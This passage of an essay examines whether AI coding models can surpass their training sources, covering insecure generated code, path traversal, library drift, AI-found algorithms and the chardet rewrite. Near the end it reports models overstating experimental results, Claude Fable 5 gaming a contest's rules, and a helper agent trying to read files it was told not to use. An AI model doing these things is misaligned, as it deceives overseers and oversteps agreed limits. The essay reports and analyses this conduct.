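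The researchers used Semgrep both to clean the data and to grade the results. They checked 400 of its findings by hand and found that 97.75 percent were genuine, but checking findings doesn't show which flaws the tool missed. It would miss a wrong discount calculation, for example, because that matches no general pattern. The copy of DeepSeek-Coder trained on the cleaned data still wrote some flawed code. Those flaws may come from the model's original two trillion tokens of training data, which the researchers could not clean, or from the model's own mistakes.

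This evidence suggests that the code a small model writes by default is roughly as flawed as its training data is on average. The first copy's flaw rate was slightly above that of its training functions. But the developer chooses the training data, and the second copy's flaw rate was less than half that of the original data.

Frontier models may behave differently because they go through reinforcement learning after they are trained to imitate, whereas DeepSeek-Coder's last stage of training was imitating functions like those in the test. Reinforcement learning should make a model less likely to reproduce the most common pattern, but a reward for passing tests doesn't discourage flaws that the tests don't detect. Larger models are also more likely to have learned the safer alternative, even when they don't use it.

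### How a fault survives training

*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 studies of how problems in training data lead to flaws in generated code. It distinguishes direct mechanisms, in which a model memorises faulty code, from indirect ones, in which an unbalanced mixture of data distorts what the model learns.

A model can reproduce a fault more or less often than it appears in the training data, depending on how common the fault is. If 60 percent of the relevant training programs contain a fault, a model that always writes the most likely continuation will reproduce it every time.

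Models may also use outdated interfaces, because code written before a library changed usually stays online. One example in the review is `urllib2`, a Python 2 module for fetching web pages, which Python 3 removed. A model that has seen it in many older programs may import it into a new Python 3 program, which then fails at the import.

A model can also recall a method without the conditions that made it safe. MD5 is adequate for detecting accidental damage to a file but not for a digital signature, because an attacker can construct two documents with the same hash. The request about vehicle listings did not say what the hash was for, so Semgrep's warning there may have been a false alarm. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a study of AI-written changes in public repositories, describes a change by Copilot that started another program with the option `shell=True`, which passes the command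 through the system's command line. This is harmless if the command is fixed, but a user who supplies part of it may be able to add a second command.

He et al. overgeneralize when they conclude that flaws in generated code are deeply rooted in the training data and rarely just failures of reasoning. Some errors have a better explanation. For example, the missing error checks in Claude's C compiler probably had more to do with the compiler's tests.

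### A file server copied since 2010

Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, followed one faulty snippet from its apparent origin to the answers of chatbots. It is a short JavaScript program that sends files from a folder to anyone who requests them over the web. Two lines decide which file to send:

`const uri = url.parse(request.url).pathname;`
`const filename = path.join(process.cwd(), uri);`

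The first line takes the path from the requested address, and the second appends it to the program's own folder. If that folder is `/home/myapp` and the visitor asks for `/index.html`, the program sends `/home/myapp/index.html`. Two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so a request for `/../../etc/passwd` goes up twice, out of the program's folder, and returns a system file that lists the computer's user accounts. An attacker can read passwords and keys the same way. To prevent this, the program can resolve the dots and check that the resulting path still begins with `/home/myapp/` before it reads anything.

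The oldest copy the researchers found was posted in 2010 on a GitHub page for sharing snippets. Commenters pointed out the fault in 2012 and again in 2014, when someone else tested the code and declared it safe. The same argument recurred in 2018. By then the snippet had spread to several programming courses and to Stack Overflow, where one page containing it has had more than 758,000 views.

The people who tested it probably missed the flaw because web browsers and the command-line program curl remove the dots from an address before sending it, so `/../../etc/passwd` becomes `/etc/passwd`. The server then looks for `/home/myapp/etc/passwd`, finds nothing, and seems secure. An attacker can use a program that leaves the dots in place. Akhoundali and colleagues searched GitHub for similar code, ran what they found, and broke into 1,756 projects this way.

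They also asked eight chatbots, counting Copilot's different modes separately, to write such a server without outside libraries. Each answered ten times.

| Request | Answers open to the attack |
|---|---|
| Write a file server | 76 of 80 |
| Now make it secure (same conversation) | 42 of 80 |
| Write a secure file server (new conversation) | 56 of 80 |

GPT-3.5 never produced a secure version. The chatbots are now well out of date, and the results say little about current models.

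The experiment is good evidence that these models wrote the fault by default, but weaker evidence that they learned it from this snippet. The researchers tested whether the attack worked, not whether the code resembled the original. Joining a folder to a requested path is also the obvious way to write the program, so a beginner who had never seen the snippet could easily make the same mistake. Separating the two explanations would require a reference model trained without copies of the snippet.

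### Vulnerabilities in code from current models

Current models still write code with many known flaws when nobody mentions security. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. Each vulnerability is used for three tasks: filling in the affected functions, rewriting the affected files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions describe only what the code should do. Hidden tests check whether the code works and whether a known attack succeeds.

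The code worked on 73.6 to 91.3 percent of tasks, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5 wrote code that was both working and secure most often, on 25.1 percent of tasks, and the other five models did so on 16.4 to 24.7 percent. Every task comes from a place where a programmer had already made a serious mistake, and the researchers favoured the harder cases, so these figures don't show how often ordinary generated code is insecure.

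The six models did best on tasks where writing the code carefully is enough to prevent the flaw. On memory-safety tasks, where the usual remedy is to check that an index lies within an array, 34.3 percent of attempts produced code that worked and was secure. On tasks about exposing private information, only 0.7 percent did. Those defences depend on a policy that the instructions never state, such as which fields a reply should leave out, so a human contractor with the same instructions might also fail, or might ask what the policy is.

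Security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each model. They report that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw, and that Claude Fable 5 did this word for word more often than any other model. Fable 5 also had the most high-overlap tasks on E2E-SWE, but Sol had none. Sol may have reworded the code it reproduced, or the experts may have used a looser standard for what counts as reproduction.

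A model can reproduce a flaw without recalling the particular program. The 35 Java cases come from vulnerabilities in companies' own code, which the models had probably never seen, yet only 17.8 percent of attempts on them worked and were secure. One case required a class that imports an archive of settings written in YAML, a text format. Kimi K3's code read each file with the YAML library's default loader, which lets a file create whatever Java objects it names. Although convenient for a programmer's own files, this is dangerous when strangers can upload files. Kimi wrote 33 checks and fixed a bug involving damaged archives, but none of the checks covered a malicious file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader.

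Existing code in a project can pass on flaws too. For *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed code at the sites of 20 known memory errors in C and C++ projects and had agents write it again. Each project had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere included the necessary safety check. GPT-5.6 Sol's code built and withstood the known attack in 91 percent of attempts when the similar code included the check, and in 42 percent when it did not. The average gap for five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35.4 percentage points.

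The models' weights were the same in both versions, so training data can't explain that gap. A flaw in an agent's code may therefore have come from a file the agent had just read. The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a separate web application beside existing ones that they didn't need to read. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that were both working and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

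### Outdated library calls

A project may need a particular version of a library, while a model has learned from code for many versions. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The models had no tools and no extra time to reason. In some tasks they had to fill in a missing call in real code, and in others they had to give a function's name or its exact list of parameters.

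| Model | Average score, unchanged functions | Average score, changed functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |

The gap was widest for the newest library versions, since people have had less time to write public code that uses them. Extra reasoning raised the scores of three models without closing the gap. When models chose the wrong function, most of the time they either invented one that no version had ever contained or picked one that existed in the requested version but did something else. They seldom chose a function from another version, but they often listed parameters that belonged to one.

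An agent that runs its code gets an error as soon as it imports a missing module such as `urllib2`, and can correct the import. A familiar function that still runs produces no error, so nothing prompts the agent to check the documentation. Test feedback is therefore much more reliable for removing faults that stop a program than for removing those that leave it running, which include most vulnerabilities.

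Older and smaller models had trouble even when the prompt told them about a library change. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, on 270 library changes made after December 2023. Given a short description of the change, the models tried to follow it 74.64 percent of the time, and 42.55 percent of those attempts ran. With full documentation, the share of attempts that ran rose to 66.36 percent.

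Older usage learned from training code explains only part of the failure. Among the answers that did not follow the change, 16.4 percent used the old interface, while 42.1 percent left out the required function. More than a third of the changes introduced new functions, for which the models may have learned no older usage.

### What models write when asked for better code

Wu and colleagues repeated their benchmark with one sentence added to each task, asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities.

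| Model | Working code, before and after | Working and secure code, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |

The sentence doesn't explain how to secure code, so GPT-5.6 Sol must already have been able to write secure code for roughly 97 more tasks than its results without it suggested. This is strong evidence against treating a model's default output as the limit of its ability. It doesn't show that the model's code is better than typical human code, because nobody gave the same tasks to a sample of programmers. The original programs don't represent typical human code, because the researchers selected them for having the flaw.

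The reminder helped little on tasks involving private information or addresses that a server should refuse to contact. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models lack knowledge of secure coding. Missing requirements would explain these results at least as well, since a general request for security does not specify which data is private.

More detailed instructions can help less than they first appear to. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) used tasks from BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications, to compare code written with explicit security requirements to code written with no reminder. Among programs that worked, 86 percent resisted every attack with the requirements and 65 percent without them. But only 18 of 28 programs both worked and resisted attack with the requirements, compared with 17 without. The percentages leave out programs that didn't work, so they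 can rise even if the model produces hardly any more usable code. However, the sample is too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

Sun and colleagues found that telling agents to follow a project's style made them more likely to copy its flaws. For GLM 5.3, this instruction raised the loss from insecure neighbouring code from 4.5 to 9 points. Warning agents not to bring in bugs from existing code led to less copying than the style instruction did, but the agents also benefited less from secure examples.

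Models can catch some of the flaws in their own code when asked to review it. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to check their own vulnerable C and C++ code for bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases. The researchers asked only about vulnerable code, so the figure doesn't show how often the agents would wrongly flag sound code. In the study by Ashik and colleagues, asking models to reason first or to check their answers raised the share of code that ran by about 11 percentage points, and checking contributed more.

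Finding a flaw is easier than fully repairing it. *SecProbe* (2026) gave agents 353 tasks to find and fix vulnerabilities, and no combination of model and agent software passed more than 30 percent of them under strict grading. Many attempts partly succeeded, and Kimi K3 averaged about 76 out of 100.

A second model might catch some flaws that the first one misses. On the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 wrote working and secure code for 113 of the 450 tasks without a reminder. At least one of the six models did so for 198, which is the most that choosing the best of their first drafts could have achieved. The benchmark did not test whether one model would detect the flaws in another's code.

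## Algorithms that no source contained

Choosing the best of several drafts improves on a model's usual output, but the chosen draft may still be no better than code people have already published. The best-source form of the ceiling claim predicts this limit, and a single technique that beats every published one on a stated measure would refute the claim. Algorithms offer the clearest test because they can be compared mathematically, by how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the input in the worst case. In the autumn of 2026, models broke several records on this measure, some of them decades old.

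### The cheapest network

Suppose a company wants to connect four towns, A, B, C and D, by cable. The possible links cost 1 (A to B), 2 (B to C), 3 (A to C), 4 (C to D) and 5 (B to D). The minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every town. Here it consists of AB, BC and CD, which cost 7 in total.

If no two links cost the same, two rules are enough to find the tree. A town's cheapest link is always in the tree, because the town needs at least one link and replacing a more expensive one with the cheapest would save money. The most expensive link in a loop is never in the tree, because the rest of the loop already connects the same two towns.

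Otakar Borůvka published the first algorithm in 1926, using the first rule. It selects each town's cheapest link, merges the linked towns into groups, and then repeats the process with each group's cheapest link to another group. The number of groups at least halves in each round, so a million towns need at most 20 rounds. Each round examines all the remaining links, so with *n* towns and *m* links the work grows as *m* log *n*. For decades, researchers tried to reduce this to work proportional to *m*, which is roughly what it takes to read the list of links.

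Karger, Klein and Tarjan managed this in 1995 with a randomized algorithm. It tosses a coin for each link, finds the cheapest network within the chosen half, and uses that network to rule out other links. Suppose the coin tosses select AB, BC and BD. Adding AC creates a loop in which AC is the most expensive link, so AC can't be in the tree. Salavatipour and Yu call such a link heavy in their lecture notes, *Linear-Time MST and Arborescences* (2025). Adding CD creates a loop in which BD is more expensive, so CD is light and the algorithm keeps it. On average, at most 2*n* links survive. A few of Borůvka's rounds reduce the number of towns beforehand, and the remaining problems then shrink fast enough to keep the expected work proportional to *m*.

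An unlucky run can take longer, and a programmer who replaces the coin flips with a fixed rule loses the guarantee, because some set of costs may make the algorithm slow. The best bound for an algorithm that doesn't use randomness was Bernard Chazelle's from 2000, *m* × α(*m*,*n*). The factor α, the inverse of the Ackermann function, grows without limit, but more slowly than almost any other named function.

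Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran then designed an algorithm that divides the graph into tiny pieces and works out in advance, by brute force, the best order of comparisons for every possible piece. The pieces are so small that this takes less time than reading the graph. According to *Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs*, the algorithm runs in the minimum possible time to within a constant factor, though nobody knew what that minimum was. The paper still lists the linear-time question as open.

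### What GPT-6.2 Astra added

Pettie and Ramachandran had reduced a question about running time to a simpler one about comparisons. Their algorithm runs in linear time if some fixed number of comparisons per link is always enough to solve the problem, however much other computation is needed.

On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which proves that a deterministic algorithm can find a minimum spanning tree in linear time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the result the next day in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). He quotes the three researchers as writing that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra at its higher effort settings. The researchers carefully checked the proof, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson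 adds that his wife, also a complexity theorist, had spent about two years on the problem.

The final step, from comparisons to running time, comes directly from the 2002 paper. The bound on comparisons is new, and a follow-up paper gives some idea of how it works. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Zadeh, 2026) starts with six rounds of Borůvka-style merging. When the algorithm looks for a town's cheapest link, it also compares links that it may need later, so it stores those results as a knockout tournament. The rest of the graph goes to a construction that Zadeh adapts from the earlier paper and calls the Find and Project certificate.

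Building the certificate requires solving some smaller spanning tree problems exactly. In Zadeh's version, if *e* links remain, those smaller problems contain fewer than 0.0028*e* links between them. Suppose each level of the process otherwise uses at most *c* comparisons per link. The total is then at most

*c* × *e* × (1 + 0.0028 + 0.0028² + …) = *c* × *e* ÷ 0.9972

which is only 0.3 percent more than the first level alone. The algorithm of Karger, Klein and Tarjan also leaves smaller problems behind, but it relies on the coin to keep them small.

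This refutes the best-source form for worst-case running time. No published deterministic method that works by comparing costs had reached linear time, and this one did. The model depended heavily on published work, as a human researcher would have. People had posed the problem, found the reduction, and shown which quantity was worth bounding. The refutation holds despite this dependence, because the best-source form is the claim that a model cannot get past the best of its sources.

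### Faster sums, shortest paths and linear programs

A single case might be a fluke, but the same autumn brought others.

| Problem | Best earlier result | New result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spanning tree, without chance | *m* × α(*m*,*n*) | *m* | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 3SUM | About *n*² | *n*^1.9992 | Claude |
| Shortest paths between all pairs | About *n*³ | *n*^2.9995 | Claude |
| Matrix multiplication | Exponent just under 2.372 | Exponent 9/4 | An internal OpenAI model |
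| Linear programming | Step count grows with the digits in the input | Step count does not | An OpenAI model |

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −7, −2, 1, 4, 6, the numbers −7, 1 and 6 do. The textbook method sorts the list, takes each number in turn, and looks for a matching pair by moving inwards from both ends, which takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers. The standard method for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. Researchers had improved on either method by only tiny factors, and many had come to assume that larger improvements were impossible. They used that assumption to argue that dozens of other problems were hard too.

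Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) report in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* that Claude found an algorithm that beats both bounds. They worked to understand it, then simplified, strengthened and extended it, and Claude checked the main results in the proof assistant Lean. Earlier researchers had already shown how to convert both problems into a third one. The third problem is to count the items that chosen pairs of sets have in common, given two collections of *N* sets all drawn from the same *D* items. In matrix terms, this means computing selected entries of a product of two long, thin matrices.

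If *D* is 100, the conversion needs about one pair in ten. Counting those pairs one at a time takes 100 steps per pair, or 10*N*² steps in all. Don Coppersmith's 1982 method for multiplying such matrices computes every entry, including the ones that aren't needed, so it takes at least *N*² steps. The new algorithm runs one of Coppersmith's methods but skips the operations that contribute only to unneeded entries. This reduces the number of steps to *N*² ÷ *D*^0.063, or about 0.75*N*² for *D* = 100, ignoring constant factors.

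Leaving out operations works here because Coppersmith's method uses an identity of ten multiplications, published by Arnold Schönhage in 1981, whose terms happen to separate well. Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention in a footnote that they had tried the same approach with better-known identities and failed. So all the main components were more than 40 years old or came from the literature on hardness, and two leading experts had come close to the right combination. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within the month.

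Linear programming means finding the best values for a set of quantities under constraints that are all linear inequalities. One example is finding the cheapest way to ship goods from factories to shops of limited size. Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method showed how to do this in weakly polynomial time. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that "weakly" means the method may need more operations, not just longer ones, when the costs are written with more digits, even if the number of factories and shops stays the same.

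In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on how many quantities and constraints there are. Éva Tardos found one for an important class of network problems in 1985, but *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (October 2026) still called the question open for linear programs in general. The paper also notes earlier proofs that no path-following method, a family that includes many standard solvers, can be strongly polynomial. OpenAI released a solution on 24 November, and its algorithm therefore can't simply be a tuned version of a path-following method.

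The exponent of matrix multiplication measures how the work grows with the width of the matrices. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI lowered it to 9/4 in October and proved in November that no algorithm can achieve a lower exponent. This limit applies to people and models alike and does not come from training data. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the October results, including further algorithms for multiplying integers, computing Fourier transforms and scheduling jobs on machines.

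### When a better exponent means faster code

These results may not make any program faster. An exponent describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, and real inputs may never be large enough for the difference to matter.

For 3SUM, the saving is a factor of *n*^0.0008. If the old and new algorithms had the same constant factors, which they certainly do not, the new one would take 1.6 percent fewer steps on a list of a billion numbers. It would be twice as fast only when *n* reached 2^1250, a number with 377 digits. The bound of *N*² ÷ *D*^0.063 holds only when *N* is at least *D*^18, so the example with 100 items assumes at least 10^36 sets on each side.

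Spanning trees have a similar problem. Cristian, in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?*, points out that α is at most 4 for any graph that could physically exist. Removing it can therefore save at most a factor of four, which a worse constant could easily cancel. Eriksson made the first explicit count for the new method and got 944 comparisons per link. Sorting a million links takes fewer than 20 comparisons per link, after which an ordinary program can build the tree without comparing any more weights.

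Before the end of November, Zadeh cut the number of comparisons per link from 944 to 5.824, and also proved that on some graphs every algorithm needs more than 1.641. Although 5.824 is fewer than sorting needs, it counts only comparisons between link costs, not the work of deciding which comparisons to make, so sorting the links is still the better practical choice for connecting a million towns.

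Recht (2026) takes this complaint much further in *Galactus the Devourer*. He considers complexity theory the best example of a field in which researchers solve the puzzles that their models create and forget the problem they started with. Huiberts makes a milder version of the point about another OpenAI result from the same week. That result is a proof that the simplex method, the usual way to solve linear programs, can take a very long time if it moves only along the edges of the exact geometric shape that the constraints define. Real solvers don't work that way, and she passes on an AI model's estimate that the smallest example has 10^(10^19) dimensions.

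Models can go beyond their best source in the techniques they use. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is evidence that they can also write programs that run faster than the best published ones. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each result, and the best programs go into the prompts for the next round. Google reported that a scheduling rule found this way had recovered an average of 0.7 percent of its worldwide computing resources for over a year. AlphaEvolve also made a piece of low-level code for training Gemini run 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent.

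These gains were measured in deployed code, and 0.7 percent of Google's computers is a large number of machines. But the gains are weaker evidence against the best-source form than the theorems are, because Google compared the new code with its own earlier code, much of it private, rather than with the best published solution. A competent engineer with the same evaluator and a free month might also have found some of the gains.

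### Getting good answers out of many bad ones

A model's output can exceed its sources in three ways, and the recent algorithms probably involved all of them.

Recombination is the simplest way to produce an algorithm that no source contained. Someone who knows 1,000 techniques can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. People have tried only a small share of these, particularly when the techniques come from fields whose researchers rarely read each other's work. A model trained on work from all of those fields does not need a new component to produce a new result. The 3SUM algorithm, for example, combines a matrix method from the early 1980s with reductions that others had designed to show that the problem was hard.

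Nearly all random combinations are useless, so the second ingredient is a way to recognise the rare good one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. This helps only if there is a way to identify a correct attempt, since one picked at random still has only a 1 percent chance of being correct. Generating many attempts and selecting the best is called best-of-*n* in machine learning.

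Even a low error rate in the checker can make the method much less reliable. Suppose 1 percent of attempts are correct, and the checker accepts all of those and 1 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it will accept about 100 correct answers and 99 wrong ones, so about half the accepted answers are wrong. More attempts don't improve that proportion. Proof assistants such as Lean are nearly free of this problem, but typical test suites are not, as shown by the incorrect patches that passed SWE-bench's weak tests.

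The formula also requires that attempts are independent and that *p* is above zero. A model that makes the same mistake every time gains nothing from 300 tries. For this reason, AlphaEvolve starts each round from the best programs so far rather than only drawing fresh samples, so it can find the improvements a solution needs one at a time. If a solution needs five improvements and each has a 1 percent chance per attempt, the chance of getting all five at once is one in ten billion, while finding them one after another takes about 500 attempts on average. This works only if every intermediate program scores better than the one before it.

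### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Reinforcement learning is the third way, and unlike search it changes the model itself. It strengthens whatever earned a reward, which can raise the chance of success on later attempts. If the chance per attempt rises from 1 to 10 percent, a 95 percent chance of at least one success takes 29 attempts instead of about 300. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning also gives a model entirely new abilities.

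They usually test this with pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts solves a task. To estimate it, they collect *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of *k* attempts would miss all of them:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With one correct answer in ten attempts, pass@5 is 1 − C(9, 5) ÷ C(10, 5), which is 1 − 126 ÷ 252, or 50 percent. At a low *k*, pass@*k* shows how reliable a model is, and at a very high *k* it gives an idea of what the model can do at all.

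Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when allowed few attempts per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew.

An invented example shows how training can raise a model's pass@1, its success rate on a single attempt, while reducing the number of tasks it can solve. Out of 100 tasks, the original model has a 5 percent chance per attempt on each of 80 and no chance on the other 20. After training, it has an 80 percent chance on each of 50 tasks and no chance on the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 4 to 40 percent. But with 256 attempts per task, the original model solves nearly all of its 80 tasks, while the trained model solves only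 50. Yue and colleagues concluded that training made existing solutions easier to sample but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. They found that learning from a stronger model's answers could widen that range.

The DELTA experiments, which Yiyou Sun and colleagues published later in 2025, suggest the opposite. The researchers built families of synthetic programming problems, some in an invented language, and chose families that the original model failed even after many attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions doesn't help a model that never produces one, so they first gave partial credit, for example for each test passed, and later switched to rewarding only full solutions. After a long period with almost no success, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent on some families. The trained models also did well on new combinations of the skills they had learned, but badly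 on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

A sceptic can answer that a model that fails many times may still have some ability. A model with a 1-in-100,000 chance of success per attempt would fail 1,000 times in a row about 99 percent of the time. On that view, partial credit only led the model to something it could already write, though very rarely. This is hard to disprove, because any program has some probability under a language model, however small. It is also not very informative, because a skill that would take longer than a human lifetime to sample is hardly an existing ability.

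DELTA shows that training can take a model from no observed success to near-perfect success, but not that the usual training does. Yue and colleagues tested fairly short training runs on models that are now old, and laboratories have since spent far more on this stage of training.

The best-source form of the ceiling claim is wrong whichever side of this dispute is right. If reinforcement learning adds new abilities, models learn from something besides human sources. If it only makes existing abilities easier to sample, a model trained to predict human text already had some chance of writing solutions that no human had written.

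### Where models fail to invent

Proofs and programs are unusually easy to check. Language models have a much weaker record of inventing better ways to train neural networks, which is closer to ordinary engineering research.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes giving two models a problem that people had recently solved with a new training method that neither model had seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but didn't fully solve the task either.

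These results match the best-source form, which predicts that models will do well if they were trained on the source and poorly otherwise. However, the newer models were probably also more capable in general, which confounds the comparison. It also covers only one method, which most human researchers would have failed to invent too. Still, the gap between 15 percent and a full solution is large, and even the models trained on the source fell short, which suggests that missing ideas were not the only difficulty.

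Prime Intellect had models including Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol run AI research experiments to improve a score, and found that no run produced a fundamentally new method. The components of the best solutions all resembled published ones. The agents had no internet access, because in earlier trials they had seemed to rely too much on other people's proposed changes. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they carried them out, and how they interpreted noisy results.

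The cost of checking explains much of the contrast with spanning trees. Lean can reject a wrong proof at almost no cost. Testing a wrong idea about training may take a $50 run, and the idea may still look right by luck. At that price, 300 attempts cost $15,000. A model can also game a score. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94 percent accuracy as fast as possible on one chip. As its title indicates, Claude Fable 5 excelled both at the task and at satisfying the letter of the rules instead of their purpose.

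People also posed the questions in all of the autumn's successes. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, writes that many of the new AI-driven results concern questions he had asked or studied over the years. These results don't test the harder task of finding a question worth answering without a list of open problems to work from.

### Checking that a result is new

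An algorithm refutes the best-source form only if nobody had published it before, and a model's own output is weak evidence of that. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026), a news story from the following May, reports that GPT-5 had actually found solutions that were already in the literature. The executive deleted the post. Searching old papers that well is useful, but it does not show that a model can invent a solution.

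AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The ordinary method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. Google presented the result as the first improvement in 56 years.

Yet Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that also needs 48. It rests on the identity

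*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ = (*x*₁ + *y*₂)(*x*₂ + *y*₁) − *x*₁*x*₂ − *y*₁*y*₂

Each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products, so the program uses this identity twice per entry, which takes 32 multiplications. The terms *x*₁*x*₂ depend only on a row of the first matrix, so the program computes them once per row, which adds eight. The terms *y*₁*y*₂ add another eight for the columns, for a total of 48. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970.

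AlphaEvolve's result was still new. Winograd's identity works only if *xy* = *yx*, which holds for numbers but not for matrices, so a program can't use it to multiply large matrices by dividing them into blocks. Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's both allow that. Applied repeatedly to ever smaller blocks, Strassen's 49 multiplications give an exponent of about 2.807, and AlphaEvolve's 48 give about 2.792. The correct claim is therefore narrower than "the fewest multiplications", and someone who searched only for that phrase could wrongly accept or dismiss the discovery.

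The spanning tree result needs the same care. The randomised algorithm already ran in linear time, and so did one by Michael Fredman and Dan Willard that does more with the costs than compare them. Nobody had a linear-time algorithm that uses no randomness and only compares the costs. The search for earlier work here is about as thorough as it could be, since specialists had looked for such an algorithm for decades and would have recognised one. No such group of specialists has looked for a faster routine for an obscure file format, so the person who asked for it may have to search under several names, and in other fields, before calling it new.

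Finding an earlier version of an algorithm doesn't prove that the model recalled it. A model could have derived Winograd's identity itself, as many students could with a hint. Distinguishing recall from derivation would require the same methods as for any other code, such as changing the problem or comparing the model with one that never saw the source.

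## The chardet rewrite and trust in code of unknown origin

Chardet is a Python library with more than 130 million downloads a month. Its maintainer had Claude rewrite it and then changed its licence, which led people to ask in March 2026 whether the model had recalled the code or derived it, a question nobody asks about most programs.

Chardet guesses which encoding a file uses to store its text. Suppose a file begins with the hexadecimal bytes C4 and E3. In UTF-8, the most common encoding today, C4 starts a two-byte character and E3 can't be the second byte of one, so the file isn't UTF-8. In the Chinese encoding GB2312, the two bytes form the character 你. The Japanese encoding Shift JIS also allows them, so chardet has to compare how often the resulting characters occur in Chinese and Japanese text.

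Mark Pilgrim published chardet in 2006 as a Python version of a detector that Mozilla had written in C++. It was licensed under the LGPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version of a library to keep that version under the LGPL. LGPL code can't go into Python's standard library, which kept chardet out in 2015. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained chardet since 2012, wanted to remove that obstacle and replace a design that had become very slow. He rewrote it with Claude in five days and released the result as chardet 7.0 under the MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping its notice in every copy.

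Blanchard reports that version 7 is almost 50 times as fast as version 6 and significantly more accurate. Version 6 was unusually slow, processing 11 files a second compared with 55 for version 5.2, so the gain over 5.2 is closer to tenfold. These figures come from the project's own tests. Even so, the old code did not limit the speed of the new program, although Claude had almost certainly trained on it.

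### What Claude knew and what it read

Blanchard asked Claude to describe chardet's design in as much detail as it could, without searching the web or running commands. Claude described the "probers" that each test for an encoding, the tables that sort bytes into classes, and the frequency analysis that breaks ties. Blanchard compared the description with version 5.2 and found that Claude had the hierarchy of probers wrong, had left several out, and had given an incorrect formula for confidence in UTF-8. Claude also used the names ME_ONE, ME_TWO and ME_THREE for states that have only numbers in the source.

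This is good evidence that Claude had learned the design from its training data. It is weaker evidence that Claude couldn't reproduce the code, because Blanchard asked for a description. A model may summarise a file badly and still continue it word for word when given its first lines. Researchers usually test for extraction this way.

Blanchard began the rewrite in an empty repository and told Claude not to use LGPL or GPL code or look at the existing chardet. On the first day, a helper agent that Claude had started tried twice to list the old project's files, and Blanchard refused permission both times. He did ask Claude to read three old files that were almost entirely his own work, for information such as which languages use which encodings.

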